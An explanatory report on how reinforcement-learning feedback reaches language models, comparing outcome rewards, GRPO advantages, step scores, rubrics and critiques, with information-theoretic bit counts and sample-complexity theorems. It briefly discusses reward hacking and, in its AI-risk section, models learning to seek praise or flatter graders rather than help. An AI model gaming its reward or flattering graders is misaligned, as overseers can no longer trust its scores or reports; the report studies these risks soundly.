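# Step rewards, rubrics and written critiques as alternatives to outcome rewards

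## How feedback reaches a model in training

A large language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers first train it to predict text that people have written. Most then train it further by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a person or a program scores the attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The score is often a single number for the whole attempt, such as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

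Developers can score each step of a model's attempt, check the attempt against a written list of criteria, describe in words what went wrong, or supply a corrected version. These are all forms of denser feedback, which in this report means any signal that can carry more information about an attempt than one number for its result.

### From a score to a change in the model

In reinforcement learning, the model is called the *policy*, a rule that assigns a probability to every possible next token given the text so far. An *episode* is one complete attempt, from the prompt to the final answer. An *outcome reward* is a single score for the episode's result.

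*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report by the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a large training run that relied almost entirely on outcome rewards. The researchers gave a base model (the model before reinforcement learning) problems in maths, coding and logic. They rewarded it for correct final answers and, separately, for putting its reasoning between the right tags. A program compared each maths answer with the known one, or ran the code on test cases. The content of the reasoning did not affect the reward. On problems from AIME, an American school mathematics competition, accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

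Most of the algorithms that turn such rewards into changes belong to one family, policy-gradient methods. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reduces them to one shape:

change in weights ∝ A × ∇ log π(y | x)

Here x is the prompt, y is the policy's sampled answer, and π(y | x) is the probability the policy gave to that answer. The term ∇ log π(y | x) is a direction in which a small change to the model's weights (its adjustable numbers) makes the answer more likely. The *advantage*, A, is a single number that measures how much better the answer did than expected. A positive advantage makes the answer more likely, a negative one makes it less likely, and an advantage of zero has no effect.

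The average reward is the sum, over all possible answers y to a prompt x, of the policy's probability π(y | x) times the reward R(y). Only π depends on the weights, and its gradient equals π times the gradient of log π. The gradient of the average reward is therefore the average of R(y) × ∇ log π(y | x) over answers the policy samples. A trainer can estimate it by sampling some answers and scoring them, then move the weights in that direction to raise the average reward. Because the reward is only a multiplier, the checker doesn't have to be differentiable and can be any program that returns a score. For the same reason, the directions in the update come only from the sampled answers, not from the checker.

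The advantage replaces the raw reward because raw rewards are noisy. Subtracting a baseline, such as the average reward, leaves the expected update unchanged. Lambert explains that it also reduces the variance of estimates based on a handful of answers. This variance is highest when most rewards are 0 or 1.

### Four answers, one of them right

Suppose the training set contains this problem. A school orders 4 boxes of 13 notebooks. The teachers keep 18 and divide the rest equally between 2 classes, and each class then buys 6 more. How many notebooks does each class have? The right answer is 23.

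The policy samples four answers. The first reaches the correct result, 23. The second calculates 52 − 18 as 44, because it doesn't reduce the tens digit after borrowing, and ends on 28. The other two calculate 4 × 13 as 42 and end on 18. The checker gives the first answer a score of 1 and the other three a score of 0.

To get advantages from these rewards, the trainer needs some estimate of what to expect. An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second model to predict it, usually one about as large as the policy. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper way, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which takes the group's own average as the expectation:

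A = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

The mean of 1, 0, 0, 0 is 0.25. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives the variance of right-or-wrong rewards as the share of right answers times the share of wrong ones, so the standard deviation here is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. The right answer gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong answer gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. The four advantages sum to zero.

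*OR Else* (2026) points out that GRPO's estimate varies with how one computes the standard deviation. Dividing by n − 1 instead of n would change the values above to +1.5 and −0.5. The full algorithm also limits how far one update can move a token's probability, and usually adds a penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model.

Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that the combined update from all the answers to a prompt equals the average gradient direction of the right answers minus that of the wrong ones, multiplied by the standard deviation. In the notebook example, the standard deviation is 0.433. It reaches its maximum of 0.5 when half the answers are right.

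When every answer in a group gets the same reward, the multiplier is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the update. If a policy solves a problem one time in four, this happens in about 32% of groups of four, nearly always because all four answers are wrong. For groups of eight, Bay and Yearick put the rate at 44% on Big-Math, a set of 215,608 problems. Their figure is based on recorded solve rates rather than on training a language model, so it will vary with the policy and the problems. *DAPO* (2025) describes a training system that discards these groups and keeps sampling until every group in the batch has mixed rewards. This restores the size of the update but recovers no information from the failed attempts, even when one came much closer to being correct than another.

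Dividing by the standard deviation also gives rare successes a lot of weight. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) gives a right answer's advantage as √(wrong answers / right answers). This is √3 for the notebook group and √15, or about 3.9, for one right answer among sixteen. The variant Dr. GRPO drops the division. Lambert sees a drawback in dropping it too, since problems with one success among many failures may be the ones most worth learning from.

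### Which part of the answer deserved it

The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum with one term per token. GRPO with outcome rewards multiplies every term by the same advantage. In the answer that ended on 28, that advantage is −0.58 for the mistaken subtraction, for the correct multiplication before it, and for the two later steps, which start from the wrong number but contain no further errors.

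*Credit assignment* is working out which parts of an episode caused its success or failure. GRPO does some of this by comparing answers. The step "4 × 13 = 52" appears in the right answer and in the one that ended on 28. If both answers word it identically and are the same length, the step receives +1.73 and −0.58, a net push of +1.15, while the wrong step "52 − 18 = 44" receives only the −0.58. The correct first step comes out ahead only because the other two answers went wrong there. If all four had opened with the same correct multiplication, the pushes on it would have cancelled exactly.

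Comparing enough sampled answers tends to separate good steps from bad ones, but real answers seldom share their wording and can be very long. In the run that *DeepSeek-R1* describes, the policy wrote 16 answers to each question, and every token in an answer received the same advantage. Answers could be up to 32,768 tokens long at first and up to 65,536 later.

PPO's second model can also help locate mistakes. It predicts the final reward at each token, and a drop in the prediction marks a likely mistake. But it has to learn those predictions from the same outcome rewards. *DeepSeekMath* gives this as one reason for not using a second model, since a predictor that is accurate at every token may be hard to train when only the last token is scored.

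### Supervised training has a target for every token

In supervised training, the developers already have the text they want the model to produce, such as a teacher's worked solution. At each position, the update raises the probability of the solution's next token. The formula is the policy-gradient formula with the teacher's text in place of the sampled answer and the advantage always set to 1. Nothing needs scoring because the text shows what to write at each point, whereas an outcome reward of 0 for the answer 28 shows only that 28 is wrong.

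Somebody has to produce those targets, and the model learns to copy whatever they contain. DeepSeek deliberately skipped supervised training before its reinforcement learning run. *DeepSeek-R1* explains this choice with the hypothesis that human-defined reasoning patterns may limit what the model explores. The high final accuracy fits the hypothesis but does not prove it.

### One wrong solution, five kinds of feedback

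Here is the answer that ended on 28, written out in steps:

1. 4 × 13 = 52
2. 52 − 18 = 44
3. 44 ÷ 2 = 22
4. 22 + 6 = 28. Each class has 28 notebooks.

A trainer could receive any of the following about it.

| Feedback | What the trainer receives |
|---|---|
| Outcome reward | 0 |
| Step scores | 1, 0, 1, 1 |
| Rubric vector | Right operations in the right order: 1. Every calculation correct: 0. Final answer correct: 0. Answer names what it counts: 1. |
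| Critique | "Step 2 is wrong: 52 − 18 is 34, not 44, because you need to borrow a ten. The method is fine, and steps 3 and 4 follow from the wrong number." |
| Corrected solution | 4 × 13 = 52; 52 − 18 = 34; 34 ÷ 2 = 17; 17 + 6 = 23. Each class has 23 notebooks. |

*Step scores* can come from people or from a process reward model (PRM), a model trained to score each step of an attempt. The scores in the table mark whether each step is correct given the one before. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, distinguish this from a second meaning, the chance of still reaching the right final answer. Under the second meaning, the same solution might score 0.9, 0.1, 0.1, 0 (the numbers are invented, but the pattern is realistic), because after the slip the policy can recover only if it notices the mistake. "Step rewards" in a paper can refer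 to either kind of score.

A *rubric* is a written list of criteria, usually with weights. If the criteria are yes-or-no questions, like the ones here, the rubric is also a checklist. If the four criteria have weights of 3, 2, 4 and 1, this solution earns 4 points out of 10, or 0.4, and many training set-ups pass on only that number. The grader is often a *judge*, a language model that grades another model's output.

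A *critique* is written feedback. It can name the faulty step, give the correct value and explain the mistake. Liu and colleagues describe how some judges write a critique before deciding on a score, in which case the model being trained may receive only the score.

The *corrected solution* shows the finished result but doesn't mark where the original went wrong. One has to compare the two to see it.

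An outcome reward or a rubric total goes directly into the advantage formula. Step scores require a small change to the formula. In one version, *DeepSeekMath* standardises all the step scores in the group, then sets each token's advantage to the sum of the standardised scores for its own step and every later one. An error in step 2 then no longer counts against steps 3 and 4, though it still counts against step 1, even if step 1 was correct. A corrected solution can serve as a target for supervised training. A critique is text that can't scale a gradient or serve as a target solution, so the trainer has to convert it first, for instance by letting the model read it and try again.

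Checking a number against a known answer takes a few lines of code and leaves little room for error, whereas step scores, most rubrics and critiques need a person or a model that can misjudge. DeepSeek did not use trained reward models for its reasoning tasks, whether to score outcomes or steps. *DeepSeek-R1* cites their susceptibility to *reward hacking*, in which the policy raises the measured score (the *proxy*) while what the score is meant to measure stays flat or gets worse.

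### Relevance to AI risk

Some arguments that advanced AI will be dangerous compare training to natural selection, which also provides little feedback beyond success or failure. An animal leaves descendants or it doesn't, and that result applies to all its genes, much as all the tokens of an answer share one advantage. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the comparison in *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, from the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Squirrels that hoarded nuts survived more winters, so squirrels came to want to hoard without understanding winter or reproduction. Gradient descent, they argue, likewise strengthens whatever internal mechanism most easily produces behaviour that scores well, and the model ends up with drives its developers never intended. A reply on the forum LessWrong, *selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient*, holds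 that training is more like a breeder's choices than natural selection. Denser feedback may weaken the analogy further, since a squirrel gets no feedback from evolution on which step was wrong. The worry about unintended drives may still remain, because Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the training data for today's models fit "be helpful" and "get people to call you helpful" equally well, and a grader who rewards flattery at every step doesn't separate the two any better than one who rewards it at the end.

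## How many bits each kind of feedback carries

The notebook answer that ended on 28 received an outcome reward of 0, while the critique identified the faulty subtraction and gave the right value. Information theory can measure this difference in bits. One bit is the information gained from the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers were equally likely beforehand. Training on outcome rewards works well, even though several researchers have counted bits this way and concluded that a model learns very little from them for the computing they use. Much of this apparent conflict comes from confusing the length of a message with how surprising it is and how much it reveals about the right policy.

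### Length, entropy and mutual information

A checker could report a wrong answer as the digit 0 or as the sentence "Your final answer is incorrect". The sentence has 30 characters and takes up 240 bits in an ordinary text file, but its length has little to do with how much anybody learns from it.

*Entropy* measures surprise. An outcome with probability p has a surprise of log₂(1/p) bits, so a certain outcome has none and a one-in-eight outcome has 3. The entropy of a message is its average surprise over everything the sender might have sent:

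H(X) = sum over all x of p(x) × log₂(1/p(x))

The output of a checker that chooses between two sentences has an entropy of at most 1 bit, however long the sentences are. In general, a message picked from N possibilities has an entropy of at most log₂ N bits, reached only when all N are equally likely.

*Mutual information* measures how much of the surprise bears on something the receiver wants to know. Lu, Van Roy and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit*, a tutorial from the AI company DeepMind, define it as the drop in uncertainty that a message brings:

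I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

Here X is the unknown, Y is the message, and H(X | Y) is the average uncertainty about X that remains after reading Y. If a checker ignored the answer and tossed a fair coin, its verdicts would have 1 bit of entropy but no mutual information with X. Occasional random errors remove only some of the information. Suppose half of a policy's answers are right and the checker gets one verdict in ten wrong, at random. The verdicts still have 1 bit of entropy, but they carry only 0.53 bits about whether an answer is right. If one verdict in five is wrong, they carry 0.28 bits.

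Mutual information measures how much an ideal reader could learn from the feedback, which may be more than a trainer learns from it. A judge that reversed every verdict would still convey a full bit per answer to a reader who knew about the reversal, but a trainer that treated the verdicts as correct would reinforce the wrong answers.

In training, feedback has to identify the right policy. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) works out how many bits this takes in an idealised case, where almost every environment has exactly one optimal policy and each policy is optimal equally often. If a policy chooses among m actions in each of n situations, there are mⁿ possible policies, and identifying the optimal one takes n × log₂ m bits. With ten situations and four actions in each, that is 20 bits. A right-or-wrong verdict carries at most one bit,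 so with one verdict per episode, conveying those 20 bits would take at least 20 episodes.

All episodes together also can't reveal more information about a target than the initial uncertainty about it, as *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes in one of its proofs. Feedback that repeats what the learner already knows adds nothing to the total, however long the run.

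A language model encounters too many situations for anyone to count the bits in its whole policy. Lu and colleagues recommend choosing a smaller *learning target* that takes a modest number of bits to learn but is still enough for acting well. Most bit counts for language models don't define such a target. They are upper bounds on the entropy of the feedback and don't measure how much of it is relevant to what the model needed to learn.

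### A right-or-wrong score

If a policy solves a problem with probability p, its pass rate, the entropy of the outcome reward is

H(p) = p × log₂(1/p) + (1 − p) × log₂(1/(1 − p))

| Pass rate | Surprise of a success | Surprise of a failure | Average (entropy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 25% | 2 bits | 0.42 bits | 0.81 bits |
| 10% | 3.3 bits | 0.15 bits | 0.47 bits |
| 1% | 6.6 bits | 0.014 bits | 0.08 bits |
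| 0.1% | 10 bits | 0.0014 bits | 0.011 bits |

The entropy peaks at a pass rate of one half, where GRPO's updates are also largest. At a pass rate of 1%, the trainer needs about 12 attempts to collect one bit, and at 0.1% it needs about 88. If the policy never succeeds, the score is always 0 and carries no information. This is a good reason to pick problems of medium difficulty and to replace them as the policy improves. Programs that learn a board game by playing copies of themselves get the same benefit automatically, because an equal opponent keeps the win rate near one half.

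Showing the policy the right answer gives it more information than a verdict on its guess, because anyone who has the answer can work out the verdict. The difference is especially large when the guess is usually wrong. At a pass rate of 1%, the right answer has a surprise of 6.6 bits, while a verdict carries an average of 0.08 bits. Some comparisons plot these two formulas over all pass rates and wrongly find that the verdict carries more information above 50%, because they compare the surprise of one event with an average over several. Suppose a policy gives three candidate answers probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and those are also the chances that each is right. Being shown the right answer then gives 1.30 bits on average, and a verdict on a sampled guess gives 0.89.

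GRPO scores several answers to each prompt, but the scores carry overlapping information. The blog post *sft v rl* (2025) proves a bound for problems with a single right final answer. Answers that end on the same result must get the same score. A group with M different results therefore has at most M + 1 possible patterns of scores, since either one result is right or none is, and it carries at most log₂(M + 1) bits about the right answer. The four notebook answers ended on 23, 28, 18 and 18, which makes three different results and at most 2 bits. A group of 16 answers carries at most 4.1 bits, and usually much less. For example, if the right answer were equally likely to be any of 1,000 numbers, 16 different guesses would yield about 0.18 bits.

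This bound applies to the answer to one problem, but training is meant to improve the policy on other problems too. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) uses a looser count of k × H(p) bits per prompt, where k is the number of sampled answers. For the notebook group, that is 4 × 0.81, or about 3.2 bits.

### Step labels and rubrics

The same counting gives upper bounds for the other kinds of feedback.

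| Feedback on one attempt | Possible messages | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong | 2 | 1 bit |
| Position of the first error in ten steps, or "none" | 11 | 3.5 bits |
| Number of criteria met, out of twenty | 21 | 4.4 bits |
| Ten right-or-wrong step labels | 1,024 | 10 bits |
| Twenty yes-or-no criteria, reported separately | 1,048,576 | 20 bits |
| A critique of 50 tokens | about 10²⁵⁰ | about 830 bits |

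Feedback on an attempt reaches these upper bounds only if every possible message is equally likely. A competent policy gets most steps right, so the feedback carries fewer bits. Suppose each of ten steps is right with probability 90%, independently of the others. The ten labels then have 4.7 bits of entropy, and the position of the first error has 3.1. A verdict on whether the whole solution is correct has 0.93 bits, because about 35% of attempts contain no error. The labels therefore carry about five times as many bits as the verdict, compared with ten times at the upper bounds. The position of the first error contains about two thirds of the information in the labels, and a grader can stop reading at that error.

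Denser labels raise the maximum number of bits further. *sft v rl* shows that labeling each of T tokens right or wrong can carry up to T bits. In a toy case that reaches this limit, each target token is 0 or 1 with equal chance, so a label on the policy's guess reveals the target exactly. With a real vocabulary of around 100,000 tokens, a label of "wrong" rules out only one token.

Rubric criteria also overlap. In the notebook rubric, a solution with the right operations and no calculation errors must have the right final answer, so some combinations of scores can never occur. Twenty criteria that are mostly met or missed together may carry only a few bits.

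Much of the remaining information is lost when the trainer adds up the judgments on the criteria. By the *data-processing inequality*, which Lu and colleagues state in their tutorial, anything computed from a message carries no more information about something else than the message does. The total is computed from the separate judgments, so it can lose information but not add any. If twenty criteria are independent and each is met half the time, the separate judgments carry 20 bits and their total carries about 3.2. A score of 10 out of 20 could come from 184,756 different sets of met criteria.

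The notebook rubric has the same problem on a smaller scale. The answer that ended on 28 earned 4 points for its operations and units. A solution with muddled operations, bad arithmetic and no units would also earn 4 points if its final answer happened to be 23. GRPO would give both the same advantage, even though the first has a borrowing error to correct and the second has the wrong method.

Unequal weights can prevent such collisions. With weights of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, every set of met criteria has its own total, so no information is lost. This wouldn't help training much, because the policy-gradient formula uses the total only as a multiplier and never recovers which criteria were met. The criterion with the largest weight would also make most of the others count for little. Keeping the criteria separate is useful only if the training method uses each one differently.

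### A critique of fifty tokens

The figure of 830 bits for a 50-token critique assumes a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, so each token takes log₂ 100,000, or 16.6 bits, to specify. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, gives two lower estimates per token in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). Some tokens are much more common than others, which brings the average down to about 11 bits. The preceding text also makes the next token easier to predict, which reduces the average to about 3 bits. At that rate, the critique has roughly 150 bits of entropy.

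Most of those bits encode wording. A critic can phrase the same objection in an enormous number of ways, and the choice among them uses bits without affecting what the policy should do. The useful content of the notebook critique is only about seven or eight bits. Saying which of four steps went wrong first, or that none did, takes at most log₂ 5, or 2.3 bits. If there are eight common kinds of slip, naming the failure to borrow takes 3 more. The right value, 34, adds nothing for a reader who can do the subtraction, and perhaps 2 bits for one who would get it right a quarter of the time. These numbers are rough, but even ten times the total would be far below the bound of 830.

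A long, fluent critique can still carry little information. For example, "Check your arithmetic carefully" fits almost any wrong answer, so it provides hardly any information about a particular one. If a judge passes on only a whole-number score from 1 to 10, the policy receives at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3, bits.

Even so, a good critique carries several times as much information as a verdict, and it can identify what went wrong, which a verdict can't. A pass rate of 25% might reflect a dozen different mistakes. A thousand verdicts on whole answers would measure that rate precisely but wouldn't identify any of the mistakes unless the trainer compared the answers with each other.

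### Estimates for real training runs

*LoRA Without Regret* (2025), by John Schulman and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, gives the best-known estimate. It estimates that policy-gradient training provides roughly one bit per episode, whatever the episode's length, while supervised training provides roughly one bit per token. With thousands of tokens in an episode, a model would absorb about a thousandth as much information per token from reinforcement learning as from supervised training.

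They used this to predict how much of a model needs to change. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes a model's weight matrices and trains a small correction to each, the product of two thin matrices. The rank is the width of the thin matrices, and 1 is the minimum. For Llama-3.1-8B, a model from Meta with 8 billion weights, a rank-1 adapter has about 3 million adjustable numbers. A run with 10,000 maths problems and 32 attempts at each yields at most 320,000 bits, so the adapter should have more than enough capacity. In their experiments on two sets of maths problems, rank-1 adapters did perform as well as training all the weights. By the same reasoning, denser rewards should need larger adapters.

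The result agrees with the estimate but hardly tests it. Thinking Machines Lab cites earlier work that found networks can store about 2 bits per trainable parameter. At that rate, a rank-1 adapter could hold about 6 million bits, or 19 per episode, so the experiment would have come out the same if each episode had supplied ten bits.

Morris and colleagues shrank the trainable part much further. They trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of 7,500 school word problems, by adjusting only 13 numbers of 16 bits each. Fixed random matrices spread the effect of these numbers across the whole network. The model reached 91% accuracy with GRPO and right-or-wrong rewards, compared with 83% with supervised training of the same 13 numbers.

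Four attempts per problem over three passes produced 90,000 verdicts, and the resulting update is a file of 208 bits. An episode can provide at most one bit, but this run's update holds far less than that per episode. Most of the verdicts must have repeated information from earlier ones.

Part of the gain may reflect differences in prompting or scoring, because the untrained model starts at 76% in this experiment but is listed at 88% in a table for a second experiment in the same paper. The second experiment used harder training problems and gives more reliable evidence. Training thirteen numbers raised the average over six maths benchmarks from 40.3% to 50.1%, while training the whole model raised it to 55.2%. Llama models responded much less to tiny updates than Qwen models did, and Morris and colleagues mention that Qwen's earlier training may have included similar problems. They also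 suggest that the model already had the necessary knowledge and that training mainly changed its style, for instance by making its answers longer.

Ord takes 10,000 tokens as a typical response length for reasoning models of the time, at which reinforcement learning provides less than 0.0001 bits per generated token. On a million-token task, it provides less than a millionth of a bit per token. Text prediction provides about 3 bits per token, so he concludes that reinforcement learning on the longest tasks provides around a millionth as much information for the same amount of computing.

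He cautions that both figures are upper limits, so a model may learn less. Partial credit would raise the limit for reinforcement learning. A 32-bit score could in principle carry 32 bits, though he doubts a model could use more than a few of them. The gap also depends on giving no score until the end, so it is as much an argument for denser feedback as a criticism of reinforcement learning.

### The gradient is a long vector

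A verdict of 0 or 1 carries at most one bit, even though the resulting update changes billions of weights, each by its own amount. The direction of the update comes from the sampled answer, not from the checker. With a fixed baseline, each verdict leads to one particular update. Both updates could be computed before the checker runs, so the verdict only selects which one to apply.

Thinking Machines Lab and *sft v rl* both prove this with the data-processing inequality. The update depends only on the sampled answer and its reward. The answer comes from the policy alone and is independent of the unknown, so the update can't contain more information about the unknown than the reward does.

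The assumption about the answer is reasonable when a model solves a maths problem without tools, but it fails when the model runs code, reads error messages or looks things up, because the transcript then includes text the policy didn't generate. Thinking Machines Lab accepts that the one-bit estimate may hold only for policy-gradient methods. An algorithm that also trained the model to predict what it observes could learn much more from the same episode.

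The objection is partly right. The direction, which depends on what the model has already learned, determines how much a verdict on one answer changes the model's other answers. A bit that changes how the model subtracts in every problem has a larger effect than a bit that changes one sentence.

### A rare success is worth more

A rarer success carries more information. By the formula for surprise, a success carries about 20 bits when the pass rate is one in a million and 3.3 bits when it is one in ten. But at the lower rate the policy fails about a million times for each success, and each failure carries almost no information. The average is therefore only about 0.00002 bits per attempt, compared with 0.47 at a pass rate of one in ten.

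How much the learner gains per attempt depends on who searches for the solution. *sft v rl* illustrates this with worked examples from an expert. If the policy would succeed with probability α, an expert's solution carries log₂(1/α) bits, and the learner gets them in a single example. If the trainer instead samples from the policy and keeps only the successes, it needs about 1/α attempts for each success, and each attempt again yields less than one bit on average.

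GRPO makes a larger update for a rare success, but this doesn't make the answer any more informative. The update is just as large if the success was a fluke.

### Why a few bits can be enough

Bits measure how surprising a message is, regardless of its importance. Lu and colleagues borrow an example from the decision theorist Ronald Howard: if eating whale steak for supper and losing all one's money on the stock market are equally probable, news of either carries the same information. Communication engineers try to transmit as many bits as possible, but a learner needs the bits that help it get reward. The verdict on a maths answer is always about success at the task, whereas many of the bits in ordinary text reflect how the writer happened to phrase a sentence.

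Morris and colleagues use this difference to explain the 13-number result. A worked solution doesn't mark which of its features matter, so a model trained on it with supervision has to learn the author's phrasing along with the useful reasoning. In reinforcement learning, only the features that lead to success correlate with the reward, so over many samples their effects on the model add up while the effects of other features average out. This is a hypothesis, though it does predict the poor results of supervised training at 13 numbers.

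The averaging takes many samples, however, and any one update is mostly noise.

The rest of the explanation is the model's prior knowledge. Three bits of feedback can fix a policy's behaviour in a thousand subtraction problems only if the policy already treats those problems as alike. Otherwise it would need separate information about each. Training on text has built many such connections, so reinforcement learning often selects among skills the model already has. Learning a language from verdicts alone would take far more bits than they supply, and a model that never succeeds gets no information from them. This also fits the uneven results of reinforcement learning, which can sharply improve performance on one kind of task and leave it unchanged on similar tasks.

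Extra bits can still help if they concern the task. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* describes a method in which the policy writes its own answers and a stronger model grades each token by the probability that the stronger model would have written it. The article cites results from Alibaba's Qwen team for a model with 8 billion weights. Reinforcement learning brought the model to 67.6% on the 2024 AIME problems in 17,920 hours of processor time, and token-by-token grading brought it to 74.4% in 1,800 hours. The comparison favours dense feedback but can't isolate its effect, because the stronger model could already solve such problems, while the checker used in reinforcement learning could only recognise their answers.

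Bits about what the designers want may be the hardest to supply. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) considers a designer who sends a message, such as a set of choices between options, from which an AI system constructs its proxy reward. The mutual information between the true reward and the proxy can't exceed the length of the message. The paper argues that safe behaviour would require an impractically large amount of mutual information.

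More detailed feedback helps distinguish between goals only if the detail depends on which goal the model has. If a grader would write the same feedback for a model that aims to be helpful and for one that aims to be called helpful, the mutual information between the feedback and the goal is zero, even if the feedback contains thousands of bits. To distinguish the two models, the grader needs cases where the helpful reply and the pleasing reply differ, and it must be able to tell which is which.

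## When finer feedback provably speeds learning

Step labels and critiques usually carry more information than a verdict on the outcome, but the extra information is worth collecting only if the learner would otherwise need many more attempts. Several theorems bound how many attempts it needs. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proves that learning from outcomes is no harder than learning from step rewards, up to a polynomial factor in the number of steps (a fixed power of that number, such as its cube). *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) constructs problems where learning from outcomes requires exponentially more attempts than learning from step rewards. The two results are compatible because they make different assumptions about what the learner's data contain.

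### Ten steps with five options each

Xu, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, give an example in which learning is far faster with finer feedback than with outcome rewards alone. A learner has to find a hidden solution of L steps. Each step has S options, only one of them right, and an attempt earns a reward of 1 only if every step is right.

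With S = 5 and L = 10, there are 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 possible solutions. Suppose the learner's first attempt gets steps 1 to 3 right and step 4 wrong.

| Feedback on the attempt | Order of complexity | With S = 5, L = 10 | Solutions left | Average attempts to succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Wrong" | S^L | 9,765,625 | 9,765,624 | 4.9 million |
| "The first error is at step 4" | S × L | 50 | 62,500 | 21 |
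| The same, plus the right step 4 | L | 10 | 15,625 | 9 |
| The whole correct solution | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

A verdict of "wrong" rules out only that attempt. A report that the first error is at step 4 confirms the first three steps and leaves four options for step 4 and five for each of the last six steps, so 4 × 5⁶ = 62,500 possible solutions remain. If the feedback also gives the correct step 4, only the last six steps are unknown, and 5⁶ = 15,625 remain.

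The last column is for a learner that starts from a random guess and never retries an option it has ruled out. With reports of the first error, it keeps the confirmed steps and changes the faulty one. It tries two wrong options per step on average, so about 20 failures precede success. With corrections, each step it guessed wrong causes one failed attempt. A random guess gets eight of the ten steps wrong on average, so about eight failures precede success.

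Reaching step 4 was lucky, because four in five random attempts fail at step 1. A report of that error still leaves 7,812,500 possible solutions. On average, the first report carries about 0.9 bits, while a verdict on the same attempt carries about 0.0000025 bits. Even a report of less than one bit can be far more useful than a verdict, because it splits one search over whole solutions into ten small searches. Right-or-wrong labels on all ten steps would let the learner run those searches in parallel and finish within five attempts.

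Xu and colleagues measure complexity with the *transfer eluder dimension*. In a sequence of attempts, each followed by feedback, an attempt counts as new if two descriptions of the task could both fit all the earlier feedback but assign this attempt noticeably different rewards. The dimension is the length of the longest sequence in which every attempt is new. It is 1 for demonstrations, because one demonstration determines the reward of every possible solution. For verdicts it can be as large as the number of solutions, because after learning that one solution is wrong, nearly all the others could still be right.

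Xu and colleagues also prove that feedback never has a larger dimension than the reward alone, as long as the learner can tell from the feedback whenever two descriptions predict different rewards. But the dimension can overstate how hard it is to learn. It can be infinite when the feedback names the best action but reveals nothing about the rewards of the others, even though the learner only has to take the named action.

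These counts are for an idealised learner that keeps every hypothesis the feedback hasn't contradicted. It doesn't update a model's weights, so the counts don't apply directly to policy-gradient training. Xu and colleagues tested a practical version on Battleship and Minesweeper, using a language model to propose the hypotheses. It generally earned more reward than the same model working from one hypothesis at a time. But both versions received the same feedback, so the experiment doesn't measure the benefit of richer feedback.

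### When a total score is enough

The ten-step problem is hard to learn from outcomes because nine right steps earn the same 0 as none. If the outcome were instead the number of right steps, like the total mark on a multiple-choice test, the learner would still receive one number per attempt, but it could work out which steps are right by comparing attempts.

For example, it could make 500 random attempts and, for each option at each step, average the marks of the hundred or so attempts that used it. Attempts with the right option at a given step average 2.8 marks, compared with 1.8 for attempts with a wrong one. With a hundred attempts in each group, chance typically shifts this difference by only about 0.17, so the right options are easy to identify. Under all-or-nothing scoring, only about one such batch in 20,000 would contain a success.

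The theorem by Jia and colleagues generalises this kind of inference. They consider a fixed dataset of attempts, each with only a total reward. A learner fits a reward to every step so that the fitted rewards add up to the observed totals, then trains on the fitted rewards as if someone had supplied them. The resulting error in estimating how well a policy performs is at most about

H^(3/2) × √(C × log |R| / n)

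where H is the number of steps, n is the number of attempts in the data, |R| is the number of candidate reward functions, and C measures *coverage*. To find C, take each action in each situation and divide how often the policy of interest takes it by how often it appears in the data. C is the largest of these ratios. In the test with a total mark, a perfect policy always picks the right option and random data contain it a fifth of the time, so C is 5.

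Outcome feedback scores whole attempts, so earlier reasoning suggested that it would need coverage of whole attempts. That coverage ratio would be 9,765,625, because random data contain the complete right answer once in that many attempts. Jia and colleagues prove that the much smaller step-level ratio is enough, up to polynomial factors. Those factors can still be large. If H doubles and nothing else changes, n has to grow eightfold to keep this bound fixed.

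The theorem also holds for all-or-nothing scoring, but C is then enormous. The outcome can be written as a sum of step rewards only if the description of the situation includes whether every earlier step was right. Random attempts reach step 10 without an error and then choose correctly once in 9,765,625 tries, so even the step-level ratio is 9,765,625. A similar difficulty arises with language models if the situation is all the text so far. Each situation then lies on only one path, so covering the last step means covering the whole answer.

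The ratio is smaller when a better policy produced the attempts. If that policy gets each step right 90% of the time, it completes all ten steps in about 35% of attempts, and C for a perfect policy is about 2.9.

### Clues that cancel in the total

Chen and colleagues extend the positive result to a learner that collects its own attempts. The number of attempts it needs grows with the cube of the number of steps and with a coverage coefficient, which measures how well the best possible dataset could cover all the policies under consideration.

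Collecting data this way creates a problem that good fixed data avoid. In a small example from the paper's appendix, step 1 always earns 0.20, and step 2 earns 0.20 for action A or 0.19 for action B. A rival reward function assigns 0.00 to step 1, 0.38 to A and 0.39 to B. Both functions predict a total of 0.39 for B. A learner that settles on the rival function keeps choosing B, and because every total it observes matches the prediction, it never tries A, which would earn a total of 0.40. The paper's algorithm avoids this problem by fitting the rewards and its estimates of future reward together, favoring optimistic estimates.

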